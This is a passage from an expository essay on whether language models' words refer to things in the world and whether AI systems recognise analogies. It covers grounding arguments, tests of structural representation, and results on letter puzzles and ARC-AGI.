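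The islander uses "coconut" to talk about coconuts. The octopus has no way to connect that signal with a coconut, so Bender and Koller conclude that it doesn't know what its messages mean. They also expected its ignorance to show, for example if the islander asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly, and they allow for a version of the story in which the islanders never notice the switch. This version is more useful because it separates what the messages are about from how good they are.

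The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised a similar problem for older AI programs in 1990. Suppose you know no Chinese and have only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese. You can look up one string of characters and find another, then look that one up, but you never get from the characters to the things they stand for. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem.

### Patterns among words and patterns among things

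The computer scientist Anders Søgaard replied to Bender and Koller that people tend to use words together when they experience the things those words refer to together, so the patterns among words mirror patterns among things. He also suggested a way for an AI system to connect words to things. According to Eichholtz (2023) in *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics*, the system would use the similar geometry of the two vector spaces to match a language model's vectors for words to a vision model's vectors for objects.

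Ramidi and Scharp apply this idea to the octopus. If it had a camera, it could compute vectors for its pictures and try many ways of mapping them onto the vectors for the islanders' words. Once it found a good mapping, it could produce a picture of a coconut without ever having seen one. The experiments that match pictures to words without using labels make this fairly plausible. But the octopus would need the camera to connect it to things outside the cable, and Bender and Koller's octopus doesn't have one.

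The physicist Jochen Szangolies has used Newman's objection against language models. He argues that if a model learns only how words are related to one another, that structure alone can't determine that "coconut" is about coconuts.

Ramidi and Scharp can answer this, because they don't rely on structure alone. In their account, a language model's words have meaning because patterns among things caused the patterns among the words, through human experience. Four spoons can have the same structure as the road with four towns, but the road didn't cause the spoons to have it. Causal history can therefore pick out what a structure is about when the structure alone can't. The account also covers words like "dragon", which don't refer to anything but belong to a system of words that people produced in this way.

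However, a causal history doesn't show that the model uses the match. Wet and dry summers cause a matching pattern in the widths of a tree's rings, but the tree doesn't use the pattern to represent the weather.

### Statistics of text as a rival explanation

Williams points out that a model's inner structure might match the world only because it matches the statistics of text. Suppose people mention neighbouring towns together more often than distant ones. Counts of how often the four towns' names occur together would then roughly match the distances along the road. The inner structure of a model that relied only on those counts would also roughly match the road, but as a side effect. Similarly, a photocopy of a road map matches the road, although the photocopier responds only to marks on paper.

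To decide between the two explanations, Williams asks two questions, based on Shea's account of what it takes to exploit a correspondence:

1. **Causal sensitivity:** does the model's processing respond to the relations among its inner states?
2. **Success relevance:** does the model's success depend on how closely those relations match relations in the world?

Answering yes to the first question doesn't settle the second, because inner relations that affect a system's behaviour can also match things that have nothing to do with its success.

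There is some evidence of causal sensitivity in language models, such as the vector that turns many countries into their capitals and the helix that models use for addition. Williams stresses that researchers have to ask separately, for each kind of relation, whether a model is sensitive to it. For instance, a model might respond to the step from one point to another but not to whether one region of its state space lies inside another.

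Success relevance is harder to establish. A text-bound model only takes in and produces text, so it isn't obvious that it could succeed or fail at anything because of how things are in Poland.

### What counts as success when a capital moves

Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news spreads slowly and most people still complete "The capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". A language model trained before the move does the same. Its answer is now wrong if its task is to name the capital, but still right if its task is to predict what people would write. Nothing inside the model has changed, so we have to decide what its task is before we can tell whether it succeeds.

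Williams uses Shea's method, which counts an outcome as a success if that kind of outcome reinforced the behaviour in the past. Frogs snap at small black things that fly past, and the habit has lasted because those things were usually flies, which feed the frog. A frog that swallows a pellet has therefore failed, even if the pellet was small, black and flying past. For a language model, the equivalent history is its training.

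In the first stage of training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the token that actually comes next in each text more probable. If someone has written that the capital of Australia is Sydney, the adjustment favours "Sydney", even though the capital is Canberra. Truth affects this training only through its effect on what people write. Williams concludes that a model with only this training has the task of producing probable text.

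Many models then go through a second stage, in which people compare pairs of answers and say which is better. Developers train another network to predict these preferences and use its scores to train the language model further. Developers often ask the raters to favour answers that are honest as well as helpful. If a rater marks down "Sydney" because it is false, the answer's falsehood is part of the reason the model stops giving it. Williams, like Coelho Mollo and Millière, therefore thinks this stage can give a model the task of answering truthfully.

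That argument is only as good as the raters' knowledge. A rater who hasn't heard about Kraków will prefer "Warsaw", and one who likes confident prose may prefer a confident false answer to a hesitant true one. Since the scores predict approval, someone could apply Shea's method and conclude that the model's task is to win approval. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that a system can have the task of being accurate even when it is inaccurate. Prey animals often flee when no predator is there, but their alarm response is still for detecting predators. This reply is convincing if raters checked the facts, but much weaker if they judged answers by how they sounded.

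Training on text alone doesn't rule out inner structures that are about the world, either. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model trained to predict tokens can do nothing more sophisticated than that. The inference ignores later training, and it treats the goal of the training as a full description of what the trained model does. In Williams's example, a model continuing a passage by someone who is bad at geography could start from the real capitals and then introduce likely mistakes. Its task would be to produce probable text, but it would succeed partly because its inner structure matched the real capitals.

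### A test that separates the world from word statistics

Williams proposes an experiment to find out which match a model relies on. It needs cases in which the world and the statistics of text differ. Australia's capital is Canberra, but people probably mention Australia more often with Sydney. Likewise, they probably mention Nigeria more often with Lagos than with Abuja, its capital. The experiment would go roughly as follows:

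1. Find a layer of the model whose activity matches both the real pairs of countries and capitals and the pairs that occur together most often in text.
2. Edit the activity so that it matches the real pairs more closely, and measure how much the model's performance improves.
3. Restore the original activity, edit it to match the word statistics more closely, and measure again.
4. Compare the two improvements. The match that helps more is the one the model exploits.

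Loosening the matches should lead to the same conclusion, because performance should suffer more when the exploited match is loosened. The measure of performance has to fit the model's training. A model trained only to predict text should be judged by how probable its outputs are as continuations of the text, and a model trained on ratings by how appropriate and true its answers are.

Nobody appears to have run the whole experiment. Chen and colleagues moved cities on a model's inner map, which changed how well the map matched the cities' real locations, but they didn't change how well it matched word statistics for comparison. Williams adds that Chen and colleagues measured success by whether the answers were true, although their models had been through only the first kind of training.

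Quigley and Maynard propose a related check of whether a mechanism contributes to a system's success now and whether the system kept it for that reason. They tried it on an agent in a small simulated world and on a set of word vectors. In both cases they found evidence that the mechanism contributes to success but could not establish why the system had kept it.

Williams's experiment also depends on which statistics the researcher chooses. Counts of words that occur together may link Australia with Sydney, but Canberra presumably follows "The capital of Australia is" more often than Sydney does. More detailed statistics contain more geographical information, which makes it harder to improve the inner structure's match with either the statistics or the geography without improving both.

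Under the rules of Othello, a list of moves determines the position on the board, so tracking the position is a good way to predict the next legal move. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, a 2026 blog post with the same title as their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that games like this are the most plausible cases in which predicting text is enough to make inner states about something other than text. Sentences about Poland don't determine its capital in the same way, because a government can move the capital without changing any existing text.

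### Which kind of grounding matters

Researchers use "grounding" for several different things. Coelho Mollo and Millière's 2023 paper distinguishes five, which we can illustrate with the word "dog":

- **Referential grounding** connects the word to dogs.
- **Sensorimotor grounding** connects it to a system's own sights, sounds and movements involving dogs.
- **Relational grounding** connects it to other words, such as "pet" and "furry".
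- **Communicative grounding** is the work that two speakers do to make sure they both mean the same thing by it.
- **Epistemic grounding** connects it to stored information, such as a database of facts about dogs.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves Harnad's problem. The other four kinds of grounding connect one representation to another, so they don't explain how the second representation came to be about anything. This applies to Harnad's own solution of connecting symbols to sensory representations, because a picture of a dog inside a machine needs a connection to dogs as much as the word "dog" does.

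Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate this with an imaginary brain implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does. Engineers fit it to millions of people from birth and train a network on the recordings to predict the next few seconds. The network would connect words with sights and movements in great detail but, like the octopus, would never interact with the things its data is about. They accept that the recordings would contain far more information about the world than text does. Still, if the octopus's messages lack meaning because it only predicts signals, the network's outputs lack meaning for the same reason, and adding sights and sounds to the training data is not enough to give them meaning.

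The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions for referential grounding. An inner state must carry information about a thing through a suitable causal connection to it. A history of selection, such as evolution or training, must also have given the state the function of carrying that information.

A language model is causally connected to most things through people. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare this to the way most of us know about enriched uranium. We have never been near any, but other people have told us about it, and our thoughts are still about uranium. A language model would be one more link in this chain of communication. Williams sees a difficulty for this view because words often occur without the things they name, as when people write about the past, the future and things that never happened.

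The uranium example shows that a thought can be about something the thinker has never encountered, but not that all of a system's contact with the world could be second-hand. People who hear about uranium have already handled rocks and metals, while a model trained only on text has handled nothing. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that this difference is substantial but don't think it prevents grounding. For the second condition, they rely mainly on training that rewards accurate answers, so their argument depends on the raters too.

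Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that the problem remains unsolved because grounding is something organisms achieve by encountering a world that matters to them. This is a more demanding sense of "grounding" than that of Coelho Mollo and Millière, who claim only that a model's states can be about things and say explicitly that this doesn't give the model a mind or an understanding of language.

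### Whether thought needs senses

Some critics of language models go further and argue that nothing can think without senses. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, puts their argument in three steps:

1. Language models lack sensory capacities.
2. Genuine thought requires sensory capacities.
3. So language models lack genuine thought.

Chalmers, one of the three 1992 critics of hand-made descriptions, rejects the second step. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna had already challenged that step by imagining a man created fully formed and floating in the air, unable to see anything and with his limbs not touching. Avicenna thought the man would still be aware that he existed. The floating man has senses, though he isn't using them, so Chalmers imagines a "pure thinker" that has never had any senses or even mental images. It might be an AI system that thinks only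 about arithmetic and proves that there are infinitely many prime numbers.

Such a thinker seems conceivable, and Chalmers takes that as a reason to think it possible unless something rules it out. One view that might rule it out is that all concepts are partly sensory. Chalmers replies that this is plausible for "red" but not for "two", and that studies of human concepts support it only for some of them. Another is that all thought depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. He finds this plausible for thoughts about water, but not for the thought that two plus two is four.

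A sceptic can answer that the imagined machine calculates but doesn't think. Even if Chalmers is right, arithmetic is the easiest case, because there may be little more to a number than its relations to other numbers, whereas there is more to Warsaw than its place in a pattern. Chalmers's remarks about water suggest that thinking about a particular city also requires some relation to it, though that relation might come through other people's reports instead of the thinker's own senses. The lack of senses is therefore a weaker objection to language models than the lack of a suitable connection to the things they write about.

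### Systems that see, run code and act

Many AI systems in 2026 aren't limited to text. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a camera or a body alone doesn't provide referential grounding. A model that receives images may learn only about patterns of pixels. Attaching a language model to a robot that carries out its commands doesn't change what the model's states are about, because earlier training on text shaped those states.

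They see more promise in systems whose training connects perception, action and success. Their examples are Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π series, which learn from images, language, the robot's movements and the state of its body. If such a robot represents a mug as 5 cm to the left of where it is, its hand will close on empty air, regardless of how people usually write about mugs. If training weakens whatever led to the miss, the robot's success conditions involve the mug itself. Bender and Koller's objection then no longer applies to the robot's states for mugs, and word statistics can't fully explain its success at grasping them.

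Developers can also train a model by running its programs and checking whether they pass a test, which doesn't depend on raters' opinions. But this makes the model's success depend on how programs behave, not on where cities are. If Poland moved its capital, a model that can search the web might find this out and give the right answer, but its inner structure could still pair Poland with Warsaw. The objections therefore have to be answered separately for each subject. A robot trained in kitchens has success conditions that involve mugs, but its states for Poland may still depend entirely on text and ratings.

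A system can act in the world without using an inner map, as Brooks's can-collecting robot Herbert illustrates. Researchers would have to intervene on a modern robot's inner relations to find out whether it uses one. Coelho Mollo and Millière also ask which part of a system has the content when a language model works with a separate memory and other tools. They add that the contents of such systems, if any, may not match human concepts.

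Agents may also have to meet a stricter standard. Sprevak and Fallon, in *Intro to the Symposium*, report Shea's recent argument that an agent's representations must be coherent in some sense, and that the agent needs a mechanism to keep them that way. The network that gave good directions despite its incoherent map of Manhattan would probably not meet this standard.

The table applies Gładziejewski's four conditions for structural representation to a rat and three kinds of AI system. It replaces the condition that the system exploits the correspondence with Williams's two questions.

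| Condition | Rat finding its way | Text-bound model trained only to predict text | Text-bound model also trained on ratings | System trained on the results of its actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An inner structure corresponds to the target | Yes: links among place cells match nearness of places | Yes, to varying degrees, for colours, places and dates | Probably much the same, since it starts as a text predictor | Needs showing for each system |
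| Processing responds to the inner relations | Plausible, but nobody has changed only the links | Yes for some structures, such as numbers | Likely for some structures | Needs showing for each system |
| Success depends on the match to the world | Likely, if the links guide its routes to food | Possible, but word statistics may explain its success | More likely where raters checked the facts | Likely for the tasks it was trained on, if it uses an inner map |
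| It can use the structure when the target is absent | Yes: it can activate the pattern for a distant place | Yes, if it uses the structure at all, since its targets are always absent | Same as for the text predictor | Possible, if it plans before acting |
| It can detect errors in the structure | Unclear | Unclear: training corrects its predictions of text | Unclear: raters find the errors | Possible: failed actions reveal errors, but it may not trace them to the structure |

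## Whether current AI systems recognise analogies

The analogy programs of the 1980s and 1990s compared situations in terms that people had chosen. A language model receives only the text of a puzzle, so it has to find the terms itself. Since 2022, researchers have disputed whether such models recognise analogies or only repeat patterns from their training data. The best models of 2026 solve nearly all the puzzles that started the dispute. It remains unclear how the models solve them and how much of analogy the puzzles test.

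### GPT-3 and the letter puzzles

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave letter puzzles like Copycat's to 57 students and to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The puzzles used six kinds of change, such as replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet, removing a repeated letter or sorting the letters. In the simplest puzzles, the problem differed from the example only in its letters, as in Copycat's ijk puzzle. Harder puzzles had one to three complications, such as doubling every letter (iijjkkll) or reversing the order (lkji).

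The odds of a right answer were 1.76 times as high for GPT-3 as for the students. At that ratio, if the students had solved half of a set of puzzles, GPT-3 would have solved about 64 per cent. Both did worse as the puzzles became more complicated, and they tended to find the same kinds of puzzle hard. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired an ability to reason by analogy, although nobody had trained it on such puzzles.

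### Scrambled alphabets

The ordinary alphabet is very common in training text, so GPT-3 might have been completing familiar sequences. In *Response* (2023), Hodel and West tested it with a made-up alphabet and larger steps between letters. People still did well, but GPT-3 did much worse on every kind of change except removing a repeated letter, which doesn't depend on alphabetical order.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) ran a larger test with 263 people and three GPT models. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet out of place, or replaced the letters with symbols, and showed the new order with each puzzle. If b and u trade places, the alphabet begins a, u, c, d, e, so replacing the last letter of aucd with the next letter in the alphabet gives auce. Someone who has grasped the rule should be able to apply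 it in any alphabet.

On the simplest puzzles, people did about equally well whatever the alphabet, while the models' accuracy fell sharply when the order was unfamiliar. These are the average scores across all the alphabets, including the ordinary one:

| Complications | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 49% | 35% | 45% |
| One | 36% | 33% | 18% | 27% |
| Two | 32% | 19% | 13% | 22% |
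| Three | 26% | 16% | 8% | 20% |

The puzzles with two or three complications didn't use symbols, and neither did the one-complication puzzles given to GPT-3. People's advantage was clearest on the simplest puzzles, and most people failed the harder ones too.

Lewis and Mitchell found similar weaknesses in other tasks. In one, GPT-4 and human participants had to fill a gap in a three-by-three grid of numbers. When the gap could be anywhere instead of always in the bottom right corner, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81 to 48 per cent, while people's rose from 72 to 77. In another, GPT-4 had to choose which of two stories was the better analogy to a third. It chose correctly for 16 of 18 stories when the right answer came first, but for only 11 when it came second.

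### Whether the failures came from counting

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that a scrambled alphabet also tests counting, which language models did badly at the time. Their alphabet began x, y, l, k, w, b. Replacing the last letter of xylk with its successor gives xylw, while a harder version moves two places along and gives xylb. When GPT-4 could write and run code, it used code to look up the positions of letters and did about as well as people.

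Looking up a position isn't part of what people mean by recognising an analogy, so this is a reasonable defence. However, Webb and colleagues also told the ordinary GPT-4 to give only its answer, whereas the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning first, which may account for some of the improvement. Difficulty counting letters also doesn't explain why GPT-4 did worse when the gap in a grid moved or the right story came second.

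Newer models have made the argument about GPT-4 mostly historical. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, tested five models on scrambled-alphabet puzzles from the same line of work, with 600 puzzles for each size of step:

| Model | One-place steps | Two-place steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
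| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

Four of the five models did better on two-place steps than people in the earlier study, who averaged 51.5 per cent. GPT-5.4 was set to reason at length. At its lowest reasoning setting, it solved 89.3 per cent of the one-place puzzles. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) still cites Lewis and Mitchell's result that people do significantly better than any of the language models, but those models date from 2023.

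Long and colleagues used only one scrambled alphabet and no complications such as doubled or reversed letters. GPT-5.4's score is therefore good evidence that it can apply a rule to an alphabet in an unfamiliar order. The score doesn't show that the model can find a new description when the obvious one fails, which is what made Copycat's xyz puzzle difficult.

### How a language model can turn words into variables

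In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) examined how Meta's model Llama3-70B completes simple patterns. Each prompt had two complete examples and an unfinished one, such as "cat lamp cat", "fork moon fork" and "tree shoe". This pattern is ABA, so the answer is "tree". Other prompts used the pattern ABB. The words were random, so the model could not rely on which words usually go together, but it was right 95 per cent of the time.

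The work is done largely by attention heads, components that compare one position in a text with earlier ones and copy information from those that match. Yang and colleagues found three kinds, which operate in order:

1. **Abstraction.** At the end of each complete example, heads in the early layers compare the last word with the two before it. "Cat" matches the word in first place, and the heads pass on that place rather than the word itself. "Cat" and "fork" therefore receive similar internal codes, which we can call A.
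2. **Induction.** At the end of the prompt, heads in the middle layers draw on the codes from the two complete examples. Both are A, so these heads predict that A comes next.
3. **Retrieval.** Heads in later layers pick out the word that plays the part of A in the unfinished example, and the model produces "tree".

To test this account, the researchers used pairs of prompts like "cat lamp cat" and "lamp cat cat". Both end in "cat", which repeats the first word in one prompt and the second word in the other. Copying the heads' activity from the second kind of prompt into the first shifted the model's output towards "shoe", the answer for an ABB pattern. Since the last word was the same in both, the heads must have carried information about its role. Switching off the most important heads of any of the three kinds also quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero.

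The model therefore uses the relation between the words, but the abstraction is imperfect because the codes still contain traces of the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest that these traces might explain why models reason better about some subjects than others. The induction heads are largely the same heads that produce function vectors, like the one that made GPT-J answer "Amsterdam".

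The Structure-Mapping Engine can also match the two examples whatever the words are, but only if someone has first written down that the third word is the same as the first. Llama's heads detect this sameness from the text. That answers only part of the 1992 complaint about hand-made descriptions, because sameness is the only relation that matters in this task, and the task has no relation that links other relations, the way "causes" does in the analogy between water and heat.

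*The Curious Case of Analogies* (2025) looked at analogies between whole stories, which have more of this structure. Information about whether two stories are analogous becomes easier to read in a model's middle layers, and models succeed more often when their internal representations of the two stories' words align closely. These are correlations, so they are weaker evidence than Yang and colleagues' interventions.

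A network can also solve the word patterns without treating A and B as roles. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks on similar patterns and then swapped the internal codes for A and B. When words could fill either role during training, the swap changed 98 per cent of the answers to those of the other pattern. When each word always filled the same role, the swap changed almost none, although the networks answered ordinary test questions just as accurately. Those networks had apparently learned which words go with which role. When Li and Webb reversed the words' roles, the networks with a small vocabulary failed.

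More varied training data made the role-based solution more likely, even in networks without attention heads. So a high score on familiar kinds of question doesn't show which solution a network has learned.

### What the ARC puzzles test

Solvers have more choice about what to compare in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, than in the letter and word puzzles. Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to make the same change to a new grid. The rule for the change is different in every puzzle and might depend on the objects' shapes, sizes, colours, number or positions.

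ARC-AGI now has three versions. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from the original set, now called ARC-AGI-1, and about 300 seconds for one from ARC-AGI-2, which requires more steps of reasoning. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle was solved by at least two members of the public. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with short games that have no instructions, so the player has to discover how each game works and what counts as winning.

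The ARC Prize foundation runs the tests and an annual competition. In November 2026, ARC Prize listed these scores for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, apart from the 70.3 per cent, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes from ARC Prize in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026):

| Test | Earlier result | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | About 54% (best 2024 competition entry) | 98.5% |
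| ARC-AGI-2 | 24% (best 2025 competition entry) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Under 1% (leading models, March 2026) | 70.3% on the standard setup, 100% on an adapted one |

Competition entries are tested on different hidden puzzles from commercial models, so the comparisons in the first two rows are rough. Smaller developers have also caught up. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the best entry in that year's competition scored 91.25 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, and that the winning programs can be downloaded for free and run offline.

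The two ARC-AGI-3 setups differ in what a model retains between turns. In the standard setup, it keeps only the notes it saves. In the adapted setup, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from earlier turns, and the system condenses long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same kind of improvement in an earlier model. People playing the games remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the adapted setup seems the better test of whether a model can work out a game, though the standard setup is better for comparing models from different companies.

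ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the version released in September 2026 scored 62.7 per cent on the standard setup and 99.9 per cent on the adapted one. On the adapted setup, it needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. Blind trial and error would have taken far more actions.

GPT-6 Astra also wrote notes in its own shorthand, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. These notes are a symbolic model of the game, and GPT-6 Astra seems to exploit their correspondence to it, since a plan based on wrong notes would probably fail. A direct test would be to alter the notes and see whether the moves changed accordingly, but ARC Prize didn't do this.

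### Right answers from unintended rules

A solver can produce a correct grid without finding the intended rule. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three models to state their rules as well as their answers. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles about ideas such as "inside and outside", and compared the results with data from people. The models received each grid as text, with a number for each colour.

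One puzzle used numbers as labels for colours, and the intended rule was to find the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 instead listed the least frequent colours in numerical order and took the second. If a row has the colours 3, 5 and 8, in that order, both rules give 5. If the order is 5, 3, 8, the middle colour is 3, but Claude's rule still gives 5. Claude's rule depends on the size of the numbers, which corresponds to nothing in the picture.

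OpenAI's o3 solved 76 per cent of the puzzles when it could run code, compared with 73 per cent for people. But about 27 per cent of its correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7 per cent of people's. The true difference may be smaller, because the researchers couldn't classify the rules behind about another 19 per cent of people's correct answers. People also saw the puzzles as pictures, so they couldn't be misled by numbers standing for colours.

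Accuracy could also understate how often the models found the intended rule. When o3 was given the puzzles as pictures, it stated that rule for 40 per cent of them but produced the right grid for only 29 per cent.

A solver may state a rule other than the one it used to get its answer, although Beger and colleagues found that the two agreed in more than 90 per cent of the cases they checked. A stricter test is whether a solver can apply the same rule repeatedly. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) made 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. They tested only models with downloadable weights, which are some months behind the best models. The most accurate one got 63 per cent of the grids right, but each model got all ten right on fewer than 24 per cent of the puzzles.

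Mondorf and colleagues also examined how the models represent the puzzles internally. Puzzles clustered more by what happens to the objects, such as recolouring or moving them, than by the concept the designers had in mind. Two puzzles that involve moving objects might therefore be close together even if one tests the concept of "inside" and the other "above". Grouping puzzles this way is a real abstraction, but not the one they were meant to test. Neither grouping is correct for every purpose, as Goodman's airport luggage illustrates.

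### Hofstadter's change of mind

In 2022 Hofstadter wrote in *The Economist* about asking GPT-3 nonsensical questions, such as when the Golden Gate Bridge was moved across Egypt for the second time. GPT-3 answered that one with a date. He called its answers "cluelessly clueless", by which he meant that it had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying.

By mid-2023 Douglas Hofstadter had changed his mind about where AI systems were heading. He told the game designer Amy Jo Kim in a podcast interview that their progress had undermined some of his core beliefs and that he expected them to surpass people before long. He had not thought that anything like deep thinking could come from a network in which signals travel in only one direction. He still criticised particular results, and complained in *The Atlantic* that summer that an essay GPT-4 had written in his voice sounded nothing like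 him.

His change of mind carries some weight because he had strong reasons to resist it, but he was reacting to the systems' general abilities, not to a test of analogy. His surprise about one-way networks can be partly answered, because the one-way limit applies only while a model produces a single token. A model that writes out its reasoning can reread it, so it can try one description of a puzzle, find that it fails and try another, much as Copycat did with xyz.

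In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), a longstanding critic of language models, is impressed and feels vindicated that the system builds symbolic models, which he has long said AI needs. But he says nobody knows how robust this ability is, and he expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. ARC Prize also acknowledges that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

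### Mapping, choosing relations and noticing

The best models can now map one situation onto another as well as people can, at least when a puzzle presents both situations together and the relations are simple. GPT-5.4 scores well above people on scrambled alphabets, and Yang and colleagues have shown how a model can do a basic version of the task. Weaker models still make many mistakes.

The gap in choosing relations has probably closed for small, self-contained puzzles. Nobody tells a model which features matter in ARC-AGI-3, and wrong guesses soon waste moves, so GPT-6 Astra's efficiency is hard to explain by shortcuts alone. It is less clear how far this extends, because the puzzles' designers limit what could be relevant to a few basic ideas about objects, numbers and space, whereas someone trying to understand heat has no such list. Beger and colleagues' study of shortcuts covers only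 models from 2025, and it would be worth repeating with models that now solve nearly every puzzle.

There is no good test of whether AI systems notice analogies unprompted. In all these experiments, the researchers put the example and the problem side by side, or gave the model a game to solve. The experiments with the fortress story showed that people find noticing an analogy much harder than mapping it. Giving the same problem to a language model would show little, because the solution is in many textbooks. Researchers would need to invent a new solution, bury it among unrelated material and later pose, without a hint, a problem that it fits.

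There is indirect evidence that current models can recognise analogies. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol has solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, including the cycle double cover conjecture, and mathematicians often solve such problems by noticing that a method from elsewhere applies. But a list of solved problems, like the history of scientific analogies, leaves out the failures.
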